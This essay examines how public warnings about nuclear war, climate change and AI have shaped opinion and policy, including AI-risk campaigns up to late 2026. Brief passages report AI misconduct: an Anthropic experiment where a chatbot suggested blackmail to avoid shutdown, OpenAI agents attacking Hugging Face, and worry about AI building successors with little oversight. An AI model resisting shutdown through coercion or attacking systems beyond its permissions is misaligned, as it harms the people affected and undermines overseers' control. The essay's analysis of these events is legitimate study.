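A household survey found larger effects because it covered different topics. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned people two weeks before the film and again afterwards. Nuclear war had become more salient, and people were more likely to say they intended to do something about it, especially if they had watched. But they also had less faith that their own actions would help. Many of these changes appeared among people who had not seen the film, so the publicity and arguments around it probably also mattered.

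Schofield and Pavelchak's results are consistent with the unchanged opinions on policy. Around seven in ten Americans already supported a freeze, so the film had few people left to persuade, but it could still make the subject feel more urgent. Two other events in the week of the broadcast could also have had that effect: the United States began deploying new missiles in West Germany, and Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks.

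*Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) allows a rough comparison of how publicity and events affected public worry about nuclear war. Pollsters for Time magazine repeatedly asked Americans how much they worried about it. In June 1983, 51% said "a lot". The figure was 59% by late September, after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and 60% after the film and Carl Sagan's widely read article on the same danger. The airliner's downing seems to have raised worry much more than the publicity did, though by September most people inclined to worry may already have been worrying.

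The most important viewer was Reagan, who saw the film at Camp David about a month early and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023) believes that it helped turn him towards arms control. But by then Reagan had been saying for a year and a half that nuclear war could not be won, and Overpeck finds no immediate change in his foreign policy. Reagan continued to deploy missiles in Europe. He also had officials speed up research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against missiles, because he thought it was the best hope of preventing a war.

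That last decision should worry AI campaigners. A leader who took the danger seriously responded by asking for more advanced technology, which his rival could easily see as a threat. Karnofsky fears that national-security officials who hear that AI is dangerous will respond the same way. But research on the shield had begun before the film, so the warning was responsible for at most some of the hurry.

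### Nuclear winter and the Kuwait oil fires

Sagan, an astronomer and one of the most famous scientists in America, warned of a new danger from nuclear war. He and four colleagues calculated that smoke and dust from burning cities would block sunlight and freeze the land. In their main case, surface temperatures fell to −25°C. He called the result nuclear winter and thought it could threaten human survival.

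Powell describes how Sagan put the nuclear winter findings before an informal meeting of reviewers and submitted them to the journal Science, then published them in Parade, a Sunday magazine, on 30 October 1983, more than a month before they appeared in the journal. A public relations firm helped with the announcement. Sagan considered the matter too urgent for the usual route, but as a result many readers learned of the theory before most scientists could examine it.

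Later and more detailed models produced milder results. By 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider were arguing that "nuclear fall" would be a better name, since the cooling could ruin harvests without wiping out humanity. Researchers still disagree about how severe the effects would be. Some colleagues harshly criticized Sagan's presentation of the idea. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a critical blog post, quotes George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who called it "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public". Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* reports that other scientists resented him for using his fame to campaign.

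The later, milder estimates of nuclear winter reached fewer people than the original warning. Powell cites the historian Paul Edwards, who observed that nuclear winter already had a permanent place in the popular imagination by the time those estimates came out. This helped the warning in the short run but later gave critics something to use against it.

Sagan's remedy was small compared with the danger. A box in his Parade article, headed "Something you can do", suggested writing one letter to Reagan and another to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. At a conference the next day, a member of Indonesia's parliament told Sagan that all his country could do was pray and prepare for the worst. Sagan replied that it could do a lot more than pray, but Powell notes that Sagan didn't say what.

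A study of American high-school seniors by Diamond and Bachman, which Powell also discusses, suggests why this could matter. Students who often worried about nuclear war tended to be interested in politics and willing to take part. Those who thought humanity would probably be annihilated tended to avoid politics. The two attitudes were unrelated. These are only correlations, and alienated teenagers may have been gloomier to begin with. Still, the findings give some support to MacAskill's fear that readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* will become fatalists.

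Sagan's clearest false alarm came just over seven years after the Parade article. On 30 January 1991, as war began in the Persian Gulf, he warned in the Los Angeles Times that smoke from burning oil wells could cool much of the Northern Hemisphere and demonstrate nuclear winter. Iraqi forces set Kuwait's wells on fire two weeks later, but no cooling on that scale followed. *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (Dallas Morning News, 1992) said that he "got burned".

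Sagan was one of many scientists who made predictions about the smoke. The Geophysical Institute's *Consequences of Kuwait's Fires* reports that some scientists expected a slight local chill, others a global catastrophe, and another group warming. Most of them had to be wrong, but people remember the famous one. Sagan had also written only that the smoke "could" have the effect he described. Discover (1992) printed a complaint about forecasting in a "sound-bite environment", where "all the contingencies get dropped out" and a speaker is left defending one prediction. An AI campaigner who says "10% by 2027" faces the same problem.

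It's unclear how much this damaged trust in anyone else. *Climate of Fear*, a 2006 opinion piece on the conservative website American Thinker, used nuclear winter to cast doubt on warnings about global warming, more than twenty years after Sagan's first article. So opponents will use one scientist's overstatement against other scientists, even on a different subject. But most readers of that site were probably sceptical about climate change already, and an insult in an opinion piece doesn't measure lost trust.

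### Climate change and the party divide

Al Gore is the usual example of a messenger who brought party politics into a scientific warning. He was a former Democratic vice-president who had narrowly lost the 2000 presidential election. His 2006 film about global warming, *An Inconvenient Truth*, won an Academy Award, and he shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2007. An English judge who considered the film's use in schools called it broadly accurate but listed nine points on which it departed from mainstream science. Gore himself probably put off many Republicans more than these errors did.

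The political scientist Deborah Guber documented in 2013 how Democrats and Republicans had grown further apart on global warming. Gore probably wasn't the main cause, because the parties had already disagreed over the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit emissions that President George W. Bush rejected in 2001. Fossil-fuel companies and the politicians close to them would have had reasons to resist limits on carbon whoever presented the film. Gore's fame may have made it easier for people to treat the subject as a party matter, but we can't tell from the timing how much he added to the divide.

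The divide has made policy unstable even when campaigners win. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Barack Obama, left under Donald Trump, rejoined under Joe Biden and left again when Trump returned. AI companies plan their spending years ahead, so an inspection regime that disappeared at every change of president would restrain them much less than one both parties accepted.

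### The leaked emails

In November 2009, somebody published thousands of emails taken from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia in England. Critics said the emails showed researchers manipulating evidence, and reporters called the affair "Climategate". Several inquiries cleared the scientists of fraud, though one faulted them for a lack of openness.

The Climategate email leak is much closer to the feared credibility spillover than any experiment about an invented scientist, because the emails came from a small group but could have made people distrust climate scientists in general. *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) compared national surveys from 2008 with surveys taken in the weeks after the leak. Americans had become less likely to believe in global warming, less worried about it and less trusting of scientists.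 The researchers concluded that the leak had a significant effect.

They also found that trust fell mostly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. Americans overall still trusted scientists more than any other source on global warming. The leak therefore damaged trust where it was probably already weakest, which limited the drop in average trust but would have widened the gap between the parties.

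Some of the decline would have happened anyway. Leiserowitz and his co-authors discuss the recession, a new president and Congress, reduced news coverage and unusual winter weather. The 2010 survey also found lower trust in a variety of other institutions and leaders. The size of the leak's effect is uncertain because a survey cannot precisely separate it from the effects of these other causes.

The leak also weakened belief in global warming among American television weather forecasters, so viewers who had never followed the story could hear doubts from someone they watched every evening. A scandal about AI researchers might likewise do much of its harm through journalists, teachers and legislators' staff, who pass on what experts say.

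Public belief in global warming recovered fairly soon. In December 2012, about three years after the leak, an Associated Press poll found that 78% of Americans thought temperatures were rising, and 80% expected a serious problem if nobody acted. Legal Planet (2012) reports that the sharpest change was among the 30% or so who distrusted scientists, although it warns that newspapers exaggerated by describing them as people who "don't trust science". The poll came a few weeks after Hurricane Sandy flooded New York. Many people apparently changed their minds about the climate while still distrusting scientists.

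The best-documented scandal of this kind caused a real loss of trust, but the loss was concentrated in one party, and belief in the danger did not depend on trust recovering first. That is fairly good news for a field whose members expect some of their colleagues to embarrass them. It's less reassuring for anyone who needs votes from both parties, because distrust within one party can be enough to block a law.

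### Whether *Superintelligence* helped create OpenAI

The usual example of an attention hazard in AI is the claim that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) led to OpenAI, which its founders announced in December 2015.

At least two of the founders had read the book. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014 and said that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman praised it on his blog in early 2015, in a post where he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he said Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI, although he may have been teasing a critic.

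Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many of the founders' emails public. A federal jury found for the company in May 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but the emails are more useful than the verdict for this question. *OpenAI Email Archives* begins with Altman's message to Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman had been wondering whether anybody could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he preferred that somebody other than Google develop it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", and Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

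The message shows how a warning can produce a competitor:

1. The reader accepts that AI will be extremely powerful and dangerous.
2. He decides that nobody can prevent it.
3. He doesn't trust the company in the lead.
4. He concludes that the safest course is to overtake it.

*Superintelligence* could have supplied the first step, but Altman's email does not mention it. The distrust of Google had another source. Musk has said that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, did not take AI safety seriously enough, and that Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates their quarrel to 2013. If that is right, Musk was alarmed before the book appeared, and it at most strengthened his view. Most of this story comes from Musk himself, who has good reason to present his motives as noble.

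Ordinary ambition may also have mattered. Fortune (2024) quotes an email in which Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". People with this kind of ambition might have started an AI company even if nobody had written about superintelligence.

The evidence therefore supports the moderate claim that warnings about AI, including Bostrom's, helped convince OpenAI's founders that the technology was important enough to build themselves. Nothing in these documents shows that OpenAI would not exist without Bostrom's book. Even if the warnings were only part of the reason OpenAI was founded, the harm could still be large, because former OpenAI employees went on to found Anthropic and Musk later started xAI.

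Judging by the emails, the usual explanation that readers grasped AI's power but missed its danger also seems incomplete. Altman had written publicly that the technology could end humanity, so he had understood the point Karnofsky most wants people to remember. He joined the race anyway because he thought someone would build AI whatever he did. To avoid creating more competitors, campaigners probably have to persuade people both that the race can be stopped or slowed and that losing control of AI would kill the winner.

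Most readers of *Superintelligence* had neither the money nor the contacts to start a rival to Google. The danger came from a few who were very rich or well connected. A quiet campaign aimed at executives, investors and officials reaches those same people, so this case is a poor argument for keeping the subject away from voters.

One famous case can show that an attention hazard is possible and how it works, but not how often it occurs. Nobody has counted the readers who took up safety research or decided against joining an AI company because of the book. Musk himself gave $10 million to safety research in early 2015. The nuclear and climate cases are famous partly because something dramatic followed them, so we can't use them to estimate how often warnings help or backfire.

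### How AI differs

Trippenbach and colleagues pointed out that viewers of *The Day After* could connect it to Hiroshima. Many Americans already had a clear idea of nuclear war, and in a March 1982 poll, 53% said they would not want to survive an all-out one. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody, and most people can't imagine what a worse one would look like. AI campaigners therefore have to rely more on somebody describing the danger, and that person's credibility matters more than it did for the film.

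AI also moves faster than these earlier issues. Almost thirteen years passed between Forsberg's speech and the last American nuclear test, and belief in global warming took up to three years to recover after the leaked emails. A three-year loss of belief is short in climate policy, but someone who expects dangerous AI by 2029 might regard it as permanent. The same person has less reason to fear slow damage like that which Sagan's critics were still trying to do in 2006.

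The largest difference between these earlier warnings and those about AI is commercial interest. Altman and Amodei sell the technology they warn about, while Sagan did not make missiles and the climate scientists whose emails leaked did not own power stations. The public's eventual tolerance of those scientists is therefore weak evidence of how it will treat Altman and Amodei. Their nearest counterpart in 1983 was the Reagan administration, which agreed that nuclear war would be horrible and presented its own weapons programme as the way to prevent one. That argument did not hurt Reagan, whose support rose on the night 100 million Americans watched The Day After, a television film showing a nuclear attack on Kansas.

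## What AI risk campaigns have changed since 2023

Campaigners have been warning the general public about AI on a large scale for less than four years. In that time, lawmakers and companies have done several things the campaigners wanted, but it is hard to tell why. Here, a causal claim counts as documented if the people who made the decision named the cause or it appears in records from the time. A claim is plausible if the timing and mechanism fit but something else could explain the result equally well, and unsupported if it rests on little more than assertion.

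### Letters, protests and paid videos

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk, but no frontier developer paused. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all signed. Signing did not require them to stop building AI or give up anything else.

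In 2025, the Future of Life Institute made a stronger demand, calling for a moratorium on superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety reported that more than 50,000 people had signed. But signing takes a minute, and the total doesn't show how many signatories were already worried.

Protests have stayed small. PauseAI says about 300 people came to the largest, in London in February 2026. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American counterpart, thinks people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting", according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. In 2025 a few activists in California, Britain and India went on hunger strike. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London office because he thought a company could easily ignore a one-day protest.

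Campaigners have reached far more people by paying popular video creators. ControlAI, a British non-profit, received just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. One video it paid another creator to make received 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of SciShow, a science programme run by Hank Green, received 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects of this kind and plans to spend $100,000 a month on them.

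Creators can also reach people the usual campaigners miss. Janet Oganah, who joined an eight-week fellowship for creators in Berkeley, mostly makes videos about AI and jobs, and about 70% of her audience are women. But a video's view count doesn't measure how many people it persuaded. Green himself leans towards thinking it "silly" to believe that AI would kill everyone, although he says he takes seriously the people who believe it.

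Some creators describe research less accurately as they gain viewers. Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper. The video then got 10 million views. Anyone who read only the new title would have thought the experiment was more frightening than its main result supports.

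The evidence therefore shows that the campaigns reached more people. The experiments on messages make it plausible that some viewers became more worried, but view counts can't confirm this or show whether anyone then contacted a politician.

### What moved lawmakers

Private persuasion produced most of the early results. Transformer credits insiders with President Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which included transparency rules, and with the British institute that tests frontier models. It also credits them with testing and transparency requirements in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Donald Trump has since rescinded Biden's order, and the European Union has moved to weaken and delay its act.

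The 2023 letters may have helped in Britain. Around the time of the Center for AI Safety's statement, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that people would be concerned by reports of existential risk and that the government was looking at them very carefully. His response shows that a head of government felt he had to answer public concern. That concern plausibly also led him to set up the AI Safety Institute that autumn, but the link isn't established because experts were urging him to act too.

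Insiders also did much to shape American state laws on frontier AI. Nate Soares advised the drafters of SB 1047. After vetoing that bill in 2024, California's governor asked a group of academics for advice, and the law the state passed a year later drew on their report. Public concern plausibly helped, because most voters wanted some regulation and that probably made the law easier for legislators to vote for. But the claim that protests or videos produced the state laws is unsupported. According to Anton Leicht, even the senators who removed the moratorium on state AI laws were responding to voters whom nobody had organised.

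Senator Bernie Sanders is a better example of campaigners influencing a lawmaker. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, two of the bluntest messengers in the field, met him at MIRI's offices in February 2026, Transformer reports. Sanders also appeared in a viral video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who now runs a research group called Palisade. By September Sanders was proposing a ban on superintelligence, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares want. It is quite plausible that this contact influenced his proposal, but he has opposed powerful corporations for decades and might have reached the same position without the campaigners. He hasn't persuaded Congress to pass a ban.

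PauseAI reports that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told the group at a Brussels conference in February 2026 that she shared its position but needed to see more public support. Her comment is direct evidence that publicity could matter to a lawmaker who is already convinced, although asking for more public support can also be a polite way to refuse.

### Why company heads began to ask for a slowdown

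On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the United States government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, several other Anthropic founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

Campaigners had spent years asking for a slowdown. At the protest outside Anthropic's office in March, they demanded, among other things, that company heads promise to pause if everyone else did. Four months later, some of those company heads supported something similar, so the protesters might reasonably have felt they had won.

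Events inside the companies explain the statement better. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes three disclosures that increased the pressure for government action:

- On 7 April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades.
- On 4 June Anthropic said that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code and that AI might soon build its own successors without much human oversight. It called for a coordinated way to pause development worldwide.
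- On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

The employees published their statement a week after the last of these. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research. 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* quotes their fear that progress could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Altman said that the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. He also said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, so both management and worried staff were involved.

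The influence of incidents and insiders is therefore documented. Campaigners plausibly contributed the idea of a coordinated slowdown, since the signatories had been hearing it for years. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI and signed the statement, wrote, in words a PauseAI volunteer could have used, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that two things, neither of them public opinion, had convinced him that companies must improve their models more slowly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* identifies them as the growing use of AI to build better AI, and the Hugging Face attack. Amodei thought that within six to twelve months, more capable agents behaving in the same way could do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside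 companies, then coordinating limits among companies in democracies, and finally coordinating worldwide.

He may also have had commercial reasons. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leader has less to lose than its rivals if everyone slows down together. But Altman, whose company was behind by Karpf's account, agreed with Amodei and also promised to admit outside evaluators. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine. Karpf's main objection is that the industry should not regulate itself, which would be a reasonable objection even if Amodei had no commercial motive.

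The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, says Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic took worries about safety into the mainstream. Campaigners could claim that they had prepared the public to listen to Amodei, but Alberto gives more credit to Coxon's resignation. Although Coxon warned the public directly, he was an insider, so his success is weak evidence of how the public would receive an ordinary campaigner.

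Anthropic has begun to carry out the first part of Amodei's proposal. It said it was giving six METR employees access to its premises and researchers, similar to what its own staff have, Mother Jones reports. METR is still much less independent than a bank inspector. During METR's study of the company, Anthropic offered a job to one co-author, who declined it. METR says anyone in that position would now have to withdraw from the work.

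Trump then signed the White House accord on safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee on each company's board. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

The accord came seventeen days after Amodei's essay and five weeks before the midterm elections. Trump plausibly wanted to reassure worried voters, especially as he had just rejected a slowdown. The companies might equally have wanted to prevent a binding law, or to show investors that they had learned from the summer's incidents. The case for crediting campaigners in particular is weaker, because they were one of several sources of the voters' concern.

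Amodei signed a voluntary accord but still asked for binding rules. In November, he proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presents these principles as a minimum and opposes a broad federal law that would override the states.

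### What voters were angry about in November

The midterm elections showed that anger about AI can have political consequences. Opponents of development won 40 of the 41 local contests over data centres that Mills (2026) counts in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have supported their construction. Other counts differ slightly.

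The elections provide much less evidence that people were voting about existential risk. In an August survey of 1,000 American adults, reported in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 65% opposed building data centres in their communities. When people explained their views in their own words, 28% of answers mentioned environmental damage, 15% a worse quality of life and 10% higher utility bills. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, and only some of those people would have had a catastrophe in mind.

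Pollsters also disagree about how much AI mattered to people's votes. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a webinar that AI came last among the issues driving votes, at 1%. But *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Both results can be right, because someone who votes mainly on the cost of living may still call data centres a major factor if they blame them for higher electricity bills.

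Some observers think a wider fear of AI lay behind the complaints about water and noise. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, said data centres represented voters' fear of losing their jobs. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought executives' warnings about job losses and other risks had reinforced a distrust of technology companies that went back to social media. This is plausible, and it would mean publicity had some effect on the vote. But jobs and power bills would have worried people even without warnings about extinction.

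In 2025 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas said the state would be the centre of AI development, but in 2026, as opposition grew before the election, he announced that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some. Abbott lost to a Democrat who promised a real moratorium. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser, concluded that Abbott had been responding to voters, which is very plausible, although Mamo admitted he had not seen the governor's private polling.

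Some of the winners gave public anger as a reason for what they plan to do. Greg Casar, who chairs the House's progressive caucus, called the result an "early tremor" of an AI earthquake in politics and wanted the new majority to protect people's jobs and lives from "AI billionaires". Senator Ed Markey promised many subpoenas. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, report that some members of Congress regard their victories as a mandate. These politicians have had only a few weeks to act on their promises.

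Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said in his victory speech that "tech titans" were building bunkers while warning that their own AI risked human extinction. He was quoting company heads, who have the most obvious conflict of interest of any messengers, and he used their hypocrisy as part of his case against them. A flawed messenger's warning evidently can help someone else demand accountability.

### Money on both sides

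The industry has funded its own campaign through Leading the Future, a network of political committees launched in August 2025 to support candidates who favour light federal rules. The investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman back it. A rival network, Public First, takes money from Anthropic and other supporters of AI safety. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported both networks' results, shown in the table, when two races involving Leading the Future's candidates were still undecided.

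| Network | What it wants | Spending | Candidates for Congress it backed | Candidates who won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Stricter regulation | More than $63 million | 17 | 10 |
| Leading the Future | Light federal regulation | At least $54 million | 48 | 41 |

Leading the Future's better success rate doesn't mean much, because many of its candidates held safe seats. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), which counts AI and cryptocurrency money together, finds that the side the two industries backed lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. These defeats don't show that voters were punishing AI companies, since Democrats did well almost everywhere and the closest races with industry money often involved Republicans.

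The most expensive fight over AI took place in a New York congressional primary in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's law on frontier AI. Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, thinks Leading the Future wanted to frighten other lawmakers away from regulating AI.

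The victory hurt Leading the Future. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. In Florida the network spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship but endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the industry's committees changed tactics because of a backlash from both parties. The documented effect of staff pressure on Brockman's decision suggests that employees are worth persuading.

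Campaigners' warnings plausibly provoked some of this spending, but investors with billions of dollars at stake would probably have opposed regulation even if campaigners had proposed it politely. Leading the Future's most famous target was a legislator who had written a law, and he would have been a threat to its donors even if he had never mentioned extinction.

The industry also attacks the messengers. Political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump call AI safety campaigners "doomers" and accuse them of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of the technology. Merve Hickok, whose non-profit works on fairness and accountability in AI, complains that money from the two camps has polarised policymakers and reduced attention to civil rights. This may harm people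 who took no part in the argument about extinction.

Other commentators blame company heads. In a post-election article in Dossier, a pro-AI writer argues that Americans voted against Amodei's "creepy brand" of the technology, not against AI. The writer finds it absurd that Amodei warns of disaster while preparing to sell shares in Anthropic, and cites a July Gallup survey in which only 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly and 79% expected it to reduce jobs. Neither figure shows that Amodei's warnings caused the distrust, so the claim about the election is unsupported.

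The writer also thinks that voters heard Amodei's warnings and rationally wondered whether they should be afraid of AI and turn it off, which is a useful concession to campaigners. If he is right, a messenger with an enormous financial interest damaged his industry's reputation and still got his warning across. That would be bad for companies that sell AI, but many people who want the race to slow down would count it as a success.

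### Violence and violent language

The worst event that critics have linked to the warnings is the petrol-bomb attack on Altman's home on 10 April 2026. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer reports that officers found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about death, destiny and existential risk. In PauseAI's public forum he used the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after a war against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that an account in his name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

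These reports make it plausible that fear of AI was his motive. But they describe an arrest, not the outcome of a trial, and they can't show whether he would have become violent over something else if he had never heard of existential risk. Police also arrested two people, reportedly unconnected to him, within 48 hours for shooting at Altman's house.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed "doomers" for the attack on Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Someone who hears that everyone will die unless developers stop might decide that violence is justified. But Altman himself signed the 2023 statement that compared the risk from AI to nuclear war, so it is hard to blame the content of the warning without also blaming him. Lehane's complaint is fairer as an objection to inflammatory language, which speakers can avoid without hiding the danger.

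PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns" the attack and all violence, intimidation and harassment, and it forbids its members to break the law. On Reddit and Instagram, many people outside the AI safety field joked about the attack or offered to help pay the suspect's bail. They cheered out of anger at rich executives, which seems to have had little to do with superintelligence. Campaigners' audience therefore already includes some people who would welcome violence.

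Transformer argues that political organising makes violence less likely because it gives frightened people something useful to do. Its main example is the climate movement, which told the public for decades that civilisation was at stake without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. The comparison is encouraging but doesn't show that organising prevented attacks. It is also imperfect because climate change has thousands of contributors, while a frightened person can easily name the heads of the few companies leading the AI race.

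An earlier incident counts slightly against the argument for organising. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat reportedly made by a senior member of Stop AI, a protest group. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. If the report was accurate, belonging to an organised group did not prevent the threat. Organising plausibly still helps, but the benefit probably depends on whether a group notices when a member is becoming dangerous.

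John Sherman's "burn them down" remark did smaller but better documented harm. The Center for AI Safety lost an experienced communicator it had just hired, and said the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Nobody has shown that the remark led to violence, or that the public trusted the organisation less afterwards. Sherman still campaigns through his own groups and speaks about AI in intense terms, so the Center for AI Safety protected its own reputation more than it changed what the public hears.

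### Whether the warnings made anyone race faster

Some warnings about AI before 2023 helped inspire new competitors, as the founding of OpenAI suggests. The most suspicious case since then is Elon Musk's. He signed the letter calling for a pause in March 2023 and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. But the claim that the public campaign turned him into a competitor is unsupported, because he had been warning about AI since 2014 and could hardly have learned anything new from the letter.

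Anthropic, a frontier developer, openly gives the danger of AI as part of its reason for competing. Amodei writes that if careful developers refuse to build powerful AI, they may leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic encourages other companies to race by racing itself, even if it also encourages them to be more careful. But Anthropic's founders learned about the danger inside the AI field, years before anyone ran a campaign for the general public, so the attention hazard in this case came from persuading insiders.

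Governments did not respond to Amodei's essay as he had hoped. Trump refused to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei had made that accusation easier by calling for a slowdown while also supporting tighter restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

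Neither reaction shows that a warning made a government speed up. Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws nine months earlier, and China was competing long before Amodei wrote the essay. The essay could plausibly have made Chinese officials more suspicious of American calls for restraint. In the race model described earlier, the leader has less room to be careful when its rival cares more about losing. A campaigner who asks for a worldwide slowdown and an American victory in the same speech runs this risk.

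Governments might also secretly speed up AI development after hearing that AI could decide who rules the world, and outsiders would have little chance of finding out. In public, though, the Trump administration moved toward tighter control after Anthropic disclosed what Claude Mythos could do, taking on what Axios calls an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper.
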